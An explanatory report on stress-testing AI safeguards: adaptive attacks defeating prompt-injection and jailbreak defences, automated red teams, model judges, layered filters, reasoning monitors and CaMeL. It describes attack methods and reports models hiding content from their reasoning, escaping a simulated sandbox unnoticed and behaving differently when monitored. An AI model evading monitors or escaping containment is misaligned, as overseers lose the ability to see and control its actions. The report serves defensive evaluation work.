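Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published the largest demonstration of what such a test can find, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero, using a method chosen to suit each one.

The attacks used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and human red-teaming. All four repeat a loop in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results and revises the promising inputs. In reinforcement learning, the scores also update the weights of the model that writes the attacks. In the evolutionary search, a language model revises the best earlier attempts.

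Three defences relied on further training with examples of attacks. One was MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent performs office tasks while reading untrusted material. The search raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against the other two, Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks, and StruQ, which defends against prompt injection. The researchers compare these results with image classifiers, where training helped only if developers generated new attacks throughout training. RPO, an optimised instruction that tells the model to resist jailbreaks, failed against 98% of attacks by reinforcement learning.

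They tested six more defences on AgentDojo: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and four detectors. The static test used one standard attack from the benchmark, and the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success, static → search | GPT-5 Mini: attack success, static → search | User tasks completed, Gemini / GPT-5 Mini |
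|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% / 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% / 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% / 75% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% / 42% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% / 77% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% / 54% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% / 61% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static test gave 0% with every defence and also with none. A developer who tested a new detector this way would have reported a perfect result even if the detector did nothing.

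PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks, so some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from blocking too much. PromptGuard had little effect on either the agent's ordinary work or the attacks. The most interesting exception is Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, where the figure dropped from 75% to 47%. That drop is too large to be explained by which 80 scenarios the researchers picked, although results also varied a lot between runs of the search. The researchers expect a larger budget to raise all the GPT-5 Mini figures.

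The remaining two defences relied on keeping something secret from the attacker, and they failed too. The researchers left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have failed against those defences in most scenarios. So the results show that these 12 defences fail, but not that every possible defence does.

The study also didn't try to measure how much work an attacker needs to do, which AISI's proposed threshold depends on, but its query counts give a rough idea. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries was 13 for Gemini without a defence and 46 with the PIGuard detector, which is about three and a half times as many but still very few.

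### Do people still find more than automated attacks?

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the study's red-teaming competition. They wrote prompt injections for AI agents and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attacked, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

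These figures compare a crowd of up to several hundred people on each scenario with a single attempt by the search, limited to 800 queries. If every run of the search had an independent 69% chance of success on each scenario, two runs would together succeed on about 90% of scenarios and three on about 97%. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

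The human results also look very different depending on whether successes are counted by submission or by scenario. In the published challenges with GPT-5 Mini, no more than 1.4% of submissions succeeded, with or without a defence, but people broke the system in every scenario. A company that reported only the 1.4% as its attack success rate would leave this out.

Rando and colleagues describe manual attacks as better than automated ones, but they rely on evidence from 2024. By late 2026, Anthropic had an automated red team called Anvil, built on Claude, that outperformed people in the company's own tests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported the result in October and said the system had found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours.

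The 24 tests were less varied than that headline suggests, because all of them were combinations of test conditions within biosecurity, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's November technical post. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers in 23 combinations and tied with them in the other. In an earlier bounty programme for biosecurity classifiers, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

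The same report describes two further tests. In the first, Anvil got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In the second, which tested whether a model would leak its private reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak, while human experts needed about 102,200.

Anthropic built Anvil and tested it on its own safeguards, so the result may not carry over to other companies' systems. The comparison also covers only the worst jailbreak each side found, so it provides little information about how many weaknesses either side missed. Still, developers can no longer safely assume that skilled people will find the worst attacks. A developer that had relied on the 430-hour bounty alone would probably have overestimated its classifiers. Human testers remain useful for finding kinds of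 attack that nobody has told a program to look for, but a human red team's failure to find anything is now weaker evidence that a safeguard is robust.

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) explains that Anvil also helps developers design better safeguards. This fixes known weaknesses efficiently, but a safeguard trained on one program's attacks may do well mainly against that program. In their experiment, Skye and Eam asked an AI agent to make a small model safer. They let the agent check its work on 338 questions and held back 337 others until it had chosen its final version. As with probes, developers could keep one automated red team out of training and use it only for the final test.

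### When the judge is a model

An automated attack produces too many replies for people to read, so researchers usually ask a language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues identify three problems with this. Judges are less accurate than people, and often count harmless answers as successful attacks. They can be fooled by the same kinds of tricks as the safeguard. They may also miss the same things the safeguard misses.

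A weak filter can look perfect if the judge that scores attacks misses the same kinds of harmful text. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful answers and an output filter blocks 90. Such a judge will label the other 10 harmless, so the reported attack success rate will be 0%, although the true rate is 10%. This is quite likely if a developer builds the filter and the judge from the same model or trains them on the same examples.

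An attack program can also learn to exploit the judge that scores it. In the tests of StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker found a way to get high scores that revealed nothing about the defence. For this reason, *The Attacker Moves Second* checked all of its reported attacks by hand. The competition needed human judges for some disputed results, even though software could check whether an agent had carried out a forbidden action.

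Companies face the same difficulty with safeguards in everyday use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. But the stronger classifier may also miss harmful conversations. If it catches only 80 of every 100, self-assessment catches about 62 of those 80 and an unmeasured number of the other 20, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The paper reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it probably catches some of those 20.

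People can check the judge by labeling a random sample of replies, including some that it marked harmless. Checking only the attacks it marked successful finds its false alarms but not its misses. Rando and colleagues warn that even people have trouble judging some replies, since few can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. For such subjects, experts need to label the sample.

### What makes a text safeguard testable

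Text safeguards rarely provide a useful gradient, so testers have to rely on other properties. The six that matter most are a score as well as a verdict, repeatable behaviour, a fixed version, a low cost per query, released code, and a design simple enough for a person to reason about.

A score can save testers thousands of attempts. For example, if an attack works only when three independent features are right, and each has 20 options, a tester who sees only a verdict may need up to 8,000 attempts. If a score rises whenever one more feature is right, 60 are enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its search is practically guesswork when the score is only yes or no. The researchers gave their program the detectors' confidence scores and had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Testers can use a similar rating when the developer provides no score, but this brings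 back the problems of model-based judges. Self-assessment does better in this respect because it produces a priority score and a one-sentence explanation as well as a verdict.

If a safeguard responds differently to the same prompt each time, even a good score is hard to use. Suppose one prompt gets past the safeguard 30% of the time and another 10%. If a tester tries each once, the results will be the same 66% of the time, and the worse prompt will look better 7% of the time. The tester would need about 60 tries of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An attacker who needs only one success has a 90% chance of getting it within 22 tries, even with the worse prompt. This randomness therefore hinders testers more than attackers. A developer can keep it in the product and give testers a version with the random choices fixed.

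If the safeguard changes during a test, the results no longer describe any one system. Suppose a red team succeeds on 30 of 100 goals in March and 10 of 100 in May. The safeguard may have become stronger, or the developer may only have blocked the prompts used in March. Testers could find out by running new attacks on both versions, but only if the March version still exists. Developers shouldn't delay urgent fixes to keep a test clean, but they can number each version and keep the old ones available. The judge needs a fixed version too. Schwinn and colleagues note that many studies use commercial models as judges, and those can also change.

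High costs lead testers to stop early. At 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios, the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* could use 64,000 queries on one combination of model and defence. That would cost $640 at one cent per query, or $64,000 if each query ran an agent for a dollar. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) lists soaring computing costs among the pressures on researchers who evaluate the most advanced models. Self-assessment adds little to the cost of a conversation, since Claude has already processed the text and writes only a few more tokens, but testers must still pay for the conversation. If the safeguard can run separately from the main model, they can discard hopeless attempts cheaply and pay for full runs only on the rest.

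Without the code, outsiders have to test through the finished product or build their own copy. If an attack on the copy succeeds, the developer can reply that the copy was built incorrectly, and a failed attack doesn't show that the original would have resisted. Despite its secrecy, Model Armor, the only proprietary detector in the study, let through 90% of attacks on Gemini. But on GPT-5 Mini the search failed in 44% of scenarios, and an outsider would find it hard to tell how many of those failures were due to the detector. The researchers recommend releasing code and giving people an easy way to try their own attacks. A developer who doesn't want to publish the code could show it to selected testers.

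Finally, a person should be able to understand what the safeguard is meant to do. Prompt sandwiching only reminds the model of the user's request, so a tester can quickly think of situations in which a reminder wouldn't help. A tester has no such starting point with a combination of six classifiers that have different thresholds and exceptions. Simple safeguards aren't necessarily strong, as the result for prompt sandwiching shows, but their weaknesses are easier to find before release.

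These properties can conflict with other goals. A complicated safeguard may catch more attacks than a simple one, and a score that helps testers would also help attackers if every user could see it. Giving testers a separate version with the score visible and the randomness switched off resolves most of the conflict. It doesn't help with simplicity, because a developer can't test a simple safeguard and then release a complicated one.

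### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

Safeguards for AI agents often read text that the agent itself wrote. Developers commonly use a second language model to review an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes beforehand, or both. In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

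A monitor can only read reasoning that the agent writes down, so AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Recent models were also better at keeping certain content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do on request, and AISI gave no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

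AISI also tested a monitor that was given only an agent's actions, which is roughly all a monitor could use if the agent's reasoning became uninformative. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better measure of the monitor, because the monitor has nothing to catch when the model refuses. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

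Such monitors can still be tested meaningfully, but the test depends on how well the agent attacks. Faisal (2026) reports on another AISI study in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*. In that study, one monitor that read both actions and reasoning missed 0.2% to 23% of harmful actions, depending on how the researchers prepared the attacks. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, so an agent that behaves well in a test may behave worse elsewhere.

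The result also applies only to the agent tested. A monitor that worked well on last year's agent may do worse on a new one that writes down less of its reasoning, so developers who replace the agent need to test the monitor again. Self-assessment has a similar drawback because the model that holds the conversation also judges it, so every new model is also a new, untested monitor.

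## Testing several safeguards together

Developers combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers around the model GPT-6 Astra: the model's own refusals, classifiers that check conversations, and searches afterward for misuse that the first two layers missed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares this approach to nuclear safety, where operators need surveillance and emergency plans as well as a reliable plant, and argues that no single technique can make an AI system safe enough.

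If two layers fail independently, and one misses one attack in five while the other misses one in ten, one attack in fifty gets past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this arithmetic and its main condition, independence. If the layers miss the same attacks, the second adds much less.

### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Suppose two layers check the same input and either can block it. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

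joint breach rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same attacks. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, the first term is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. Independent layers therefore let through 2% of attacks. With ρ = 0.6, they let through 0.02 + 0.072, or 9.2%, which is only 0.8 percentage points less than the better layer would let through alone.

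A correlation of 0.6 is close to the maximum for these layers. Because one misses twice as many attacks as the other, ρ can't exceed about 0.67. It reaches that value when the weaker layer catches nothing that the better one misses.

Layers' failures can also be correlated without the layers sharing a flaw. Suppose half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised, and two unrelated filters each miss 1% of the plain ones and 39% of the disguised ones. Each filter misses 20% overall, but 7.6% of attacks get past both, rather than the 4% obtained by multiplying the overall miss rates, because nearly all of each filter's misses are disguised attacks.

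Overlap between filters is an advantage for harmless requests. Two filters that each block 5% of harmless requests together block 9.75% if they are independent, but only 5% if they block the same requests.

The formula doesn't apply to a cascade in which the second layer checks only what the first one flags, because an attack succeeds if either layer misses it. With the same two miss rates, an independent pair lets through 28% of attacks, and a pair with a correlation of 0.6 lets through about 21%. Developers use cascades to save money. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that their final cascade costs about a fortieth as much as running one of their earlier classifiers on every exchange. To keep misses low, the first layer has to flag far more than the system blocks. Testers should attack that layer separately, since the second layer never sees what it misses.

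### Do current monitors miss the same things?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplying their miss rates predicts. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, well above the predicted 1.1%.

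Using judges from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek model was about as strongly correlated with models from OpenAI and Anthropic as the Anthropic models were with each other. A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to its value. Extra patterns for cloud computing reduced the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but adding them to a stack with three judges caught nothing more, because the judges already caught those cases.

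This doesn't make text patterns a strong safeguard. They missed 53% of harmful actions in a set that covered areas they weren't designed for. Yang also didn't test them against an adaptive attacker, who could have deliberately avoided the patterns.

A probe may complement a language-model classifier better than a second language-model classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues found that fewer known jailbreaks succeeded when they averaged a classifier's score with a probe's than when they averaged it with another classifier's. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the first classifier's than the second classifier's were. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to report the result, which makes it look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

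*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that two very different classifiers shared only 23% of their errors, and concluded that they fail on different inputs. But a 23% overlap can be well above chance. If each classifier got 100 of 1,000 prompts wrong, independent errors would coincide on about 10 prompts, or 5% of the prompts that at least one got wrong. A 23% overlap would mean about 37 shared errors.

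OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". It doesn't report a correlation between them, but it gives figures for one monitor that checks both prompts and answers. On difficult cybersecurity cases, the monitor caught 74.9% from the prompt, 79.8% from the answer and 80.6% overall. If "overall" means that either check caught the case, two independent checks with the same catch rates would have caught about 95%. The two checks seem to miss almost the same cases, which isn't surprising since one monitor makes both.

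### Seven safeguards under adaptive attack

None of those measurements involved an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. In August 2026, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed measured correlation under adaptive attacks in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open-weight models from 2023, and attacked each three times with 100 harmful goals.

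Two of the safeguards were text checks that needed little compute, one for improbable wording and one for unusual tokens. There were also two probes, a guard model, a reminder to refuse harmful requests, and a "perturbation vote", which runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. The first attack was a genetic search, which typically tried 720 prompts per goal. In the second, a language model rewrote its own prompts and typically tried 24. The table gives the results on Vicuna.

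| Safeguard | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, rewriting model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-wording filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal reminder | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
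| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | not tested | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | not tested | 83% |

A developer who had tested with only the genetic search or only the rewriting model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which safeguard mattered. The guard model looks like the only one worth having against the genetic search, but the refusal reminder did better against the rewriting model. The guard model let through 19% in that test, even though the rewriting model made a thirtieth as many attempts as the genetic search.

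The middle-layer probe shows how misleading a static score can be. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the benchmark, it ranked the harmful one higher 93% of the time, and it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search, all of which scored well below its threshold.

### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that testers can easily confuse:

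- Shared vulnerable goals: whether the same harmful goals succeed against two safeguards when the attacker tailors a prompt to each.
- Shared failing inputs: whether the same prompts get past both safeguards. The formula above is about this quantity.
- Breaches of the assembled stack: how often an attacker who targets the whole stack succeeds.

For example, an attacker seeking help with malware might find one prompt that gets past a text filter and another that gets past a guard model. Each safeguard is vulnerable on its own, but the stack still blocks the attacker if no single prompt gets past both.

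For shared goals, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These are not good evidence of common weaknesses, because the correlation was similar with no safeguard at all. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the genetic search against Vicuna without safeguards, the average correlation between runs in which goals succeeded was 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. Some goals were easier to achieve than others, and adjusting for that removed 71% of the association between safeguards.

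Every safeguard was tested on the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the unusual-token filter 7. The improbable-wording filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything. A high correlation in this test mostly meant that both safeguards were failing to block attacks.

Block counts can mislead too. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly reduced the number of successful attacks, because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway. Running the same prompts without safeguards reveals both problems.

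Developers release the assembled stack, and its performance is hard to predict from separate tests. Multiplying the six separate success rates for the safeguards other than the guard model gives a meaningless 14%, because six safeguards that did nothing would each have a rate of 74%, and 0.74⁶ is about 16%. Counting only the goals for which the search beat all six separately gives a better prediction of 47%, compared with the measured rate of 57%.

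Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance probably explains much of it. A search sometimes fails through bad luck, and each unlucky failure counts as protection when the prediction requires several separate searches to succeed. By the formula above, two searches of the undefended model, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.620, would both succeed on only about 67% of goals, a gap of 7 points with no safeguards involved. The four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested had gaps of 7 to 9 points. Under either explanation, separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was, so the practical advice is the same.

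The result for harmless prompts is more convincing because it involved no search. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some layers change the model's instructions or its prompt, so together they can produce refusals that none produces alone. The stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious.

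In this experiment, the full stack was worse overall than the guard model alone. It reduced the genetic search's success rate from 3% to 2%, which could be chance, but increased refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%.

### How far the results carry over

We probably can't infer much about current systems from the exact numbers. Both models are small and three years old, the attacks used a single message rather than a long conversation or an agent's task, and most attacks worked on Vicuna even when it had no safeguards to get past. The probes were also simpler than the ones Anthropic and Google have built since, so their failure doesn't show that a production probe would fail the same way.

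The finding that a guard model's strength depends on the attack will probably carry over, because researchers have seen the same with newer safeguards. Yang also found correlated misses among current language models, in a different setting. The methods matter more than the rates, since developers of any stack can compare it with an undefended model, use more than one kind of attack, and attack the stack as a whole.

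Correlation gets harder to measure as safeguards improve. On Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded for only about 15% of goals without safeguards, and the comparison level varied too widely between pairs of runs to be useful, from 0.171 to 0.504.

Production stacks fail even less often. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' final system, compared with 13 in about 695,000 attempts on an older one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newer system is probably stronger, but a single failure is weak evidence of how much stronger it is, and it can't show whether the layers fail independently.

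### Layers that testers can switch off

Testers can get more failures to study by switching off an outer safeguard. If an outer filter stops 95 of 100 attacks, the layers behind it are tested on only five. With the filter off, they are tested on all 100.

OpenAI ran a similar test using the best universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) from its automated search. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak, about the same as without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0%, and after further fixes it completed 0%. The jailbreak had not made the model worse at the tasks, so this can't explain the drop to 10.0%. The 0% result covers only one known attack, and AISI found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours.

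Seven layers have 128 possible combinations, but testing 16 would be enough to answer most questions: all layers on, all off, each layer alone, and each layer missing. Developers can also run the layers in an observation mode, where each layer records its verdict but doesn't block anything. A single pass in this mode produces the shared-input data needed for the formula, except for layers that alter the prompt.

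If the results leak, attackers learn which layer blocks the most attacks and which layers they can ignore. Access to the switches is worse, because it lets attackers defeat the layers one at a time and then look for a way to combine the methods that worked. The switches should exist only in the test system, so that nobody can use a tester's stolen account to turn off protection for the public product.

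### Logs that show which layer acted

For each request, the log should record every layer's score and verdict, the order in which the layers ran, and the version of each model. Without these details, testers may credit the wrong layer for a block or fail to notice that a layer never acts.

In 50 of 112 batches, Yang received answers from a different version of Claude Opus than the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the mismatch was the version recorded with each call.

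The log should also distinguish a block from a referral to a human reviewer. One of the judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals counted as caught, and 9.8% if they didn't. The first figure is right only if reviewers stop every harmful action referred to them.

A leaked log is probably the most damaging of these leaks. It contains the prompts that worked, and it shows which layer stopped each of the others and by how much. Developers already have reason to hide from ordinary users which layer blocked a request, and a log would reveal this for thousands of requests at once. Developers can reduce the harm by storing successful prompts separately and limiting who can read them.

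### A test copy identical to the product

Testers learn little about a product by attacking a different version of it. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

Small differences in setup can greatly change a safeguard's verdicts. Yang compared two collections of verdicts from the same version of Claude Sonnet, gathered with different instructions and batch sizes. The model wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in the other. An identical copy therefore needs the same instructions, thresholds and order of layers as well as the same models. Testers could confirm that the configuration files match by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated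 from the files, but they would still need the log to confirm which model answered.

An attacker with access to such a copy can practise on it, making thousands of attempts without losing an account. Any attack that works on the copy should also work on the product. To reduce this risk, developers can require named accounts, log every request and close access when the test ends.

Switching off any layer of safeguards makes a test system different from the one that will be released. Testers therefore need to look for weaknesses in the adjustable version first, then repeat their best attacks and search for new ones on a version with the release settings.

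## Safeguards built as fixed rules in code

Most of the safeguards discussed so far work by recognising something harmful, and testers can only sample the inputs that might fool these safeguards. But people can read a rule written in ordinary program code and sometimes prove what it will do for every input. For example, a rule can stop an email assistant from writing to a stranger until the user clicks to confirm. Such rules are harder to write for an agent that reads web pages, searches files and contacts people whose addresses it has only just found.

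The best-known attempt to stop prompt injection with fixed rules in code is Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. CaMeL prevents the part of the system that decides what to do from ever reading injected instructions, rather than trying to detect them as learned filters do. Those filters do badly against adaptive attacks.

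### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's budget meeting and email them to Bob, whose address is in the notes. Someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to send the user's bank statements to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the request and the notes as one stream of text, so it might follow the hidden instruction.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that runs code line by line. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the first model, the planner, sees the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Slightly simplified, the plan for this request might be:

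```
notes   = find_file("budget meeting, Monday")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the notes without showing them to the planner. It also attaches labels to the notes, which CaMeL calls capabilities. One label records where they came from, in this case a file that other people can edit. Another records who may read them, for example the user, Bob and Carol.

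On the second line, the interpreter gives the notes to the other model, which can read untrusted text but has no tools. The hidden instruction may well mislead this model, but the model can only return a value, which the interpreter stores as the address. The program contains no line that sends bank statements, and the second model can't add one. Since the address came from the notes, it inherits their labels.

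An attacker could still try to corrupt the address, so that the third line sends the notes to the wrong person. To prevent this, the interpreter runs a policy before each tool call. A policy is a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that stops private data from going to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. This policy would allow the email to Bob but block it if the address were a stranger's. A stricter policy that accepted only addresses the user typed would also stop the attack, but it would block the correct email too, because Bob's address came from the notes.

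### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define to mean that the agent's choice and order of tool calls always follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't create a new branch. For example, the plan might say to copy in the finance team if the notes mention overspending. With policies switched on, CaMeL is also meant to prevent tool calls that break them.

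These guarantees don't depend on how persuasive the injected text is. They do depend on several assumptions:

- The user and the developer's instructions are trustworthy.
- The labels on each tool's output are correct.
- The policies cover the uses of data that the developer wants to prevent.
- The interpreter tracks labels without mistakes.

The last assumption doesn't fully hold. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL has no proof that its labels always follow the data. By studying the interpreter, they found some kinds of code in which a label gets lost, and a possible leak through the loop that retries failed plans. They could identify the exact causes of these gaps, which is rarely possible when a classifier fails. They then built their own interpreter, with computer-checked proofs that rule out this type of mistake.

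The guarantees don't cover some harms, even if every assumption holds. A false statement in the notes can still end up in a summary. If a user tells an agent to make the payment listed in a file, and an attacker has altered the file, the agent will make the wrong payment while still following its plan. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures were of this kind.

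Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) object more generally, in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules will block flows that really are legitimate. The two email policies above show the second problem. The objection is a good reason to doubt that any set of policies will be right for every request, but it doesn't undermine control-flow integrity, since no context can add a line to the program.

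The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. When one CaMeL agent delegates to another, text that the first treated as data can reach the second as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that almost any such system has this flaw if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They also ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. It fell to zero when they also separated instructions from data in the messages between agents. The 0.2% represents about nine successes in 4,745 attacks, so without the proof, a test with 300 attacks would probably have missed the flaw.

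### Checking a plan before it runs

Because a CaMeL plan is a program, other programs can check it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built a tool for this, also called CaMeLoT. It can enforce rules about the whole plan, such as requiring a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express such rules.

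CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that explores every possible path, to look for a violation. If the checker finds one, it returns the exact steps that lead to the violation. These steps are much more informative than a refusal or even a gradient, and the planner can use them to correct the plan.

In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. They could check 22 of 28 existing CaMeL policies in advance. The other six depended on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can currently open a file. CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans because it treats uncertain data as untrusted.

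### What the guarantees cost

An agent with CaMeL completes fewer tasks. On 112 industrial tasks that several agents shared, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched the policies off, so the drop came mainly from planning in advance. If opening one file shows that a second is needed, an ordinary agent can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that.

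Adding policies to CaMeL cut the number of tasks it completed by almost half in a test by Garby and colleagues. They ran 16 banking tasks three times each with two models, and CaMeL completed 32 and 34 of the 48 runs without policies, but only 18 with them. Five of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 with them. The difference was small partly because about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack needed a tool call or file that the plan would never include, so control-flow integrity was usually enough to stop those. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the data, where the policies matter more.

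Two other studies found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with a rival safeguard, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on tasks that an agent can't fully plan in advance.

| Study | Harmless tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks, three runs each | 38% | 67–71% with CaMeL's policies off |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 51% | 53% with CaMeLoT's advance checks |
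| *SecureClaw* | The same 97 tasks | 30% | 61% with the SecureClaw safeguard |
| Li and colleagues | 60 open-ended tasks | 0% | 53% with GPT-4o and no safeguard |

The studies used different models and settings, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Part of the loss comes from weak planning rather than from CaMeL's restrictions. Nikolaou and colleagues used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and 22 of their 97 tasks failed with both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Both systems blocked another 17 harmless plans for breaking a policy.

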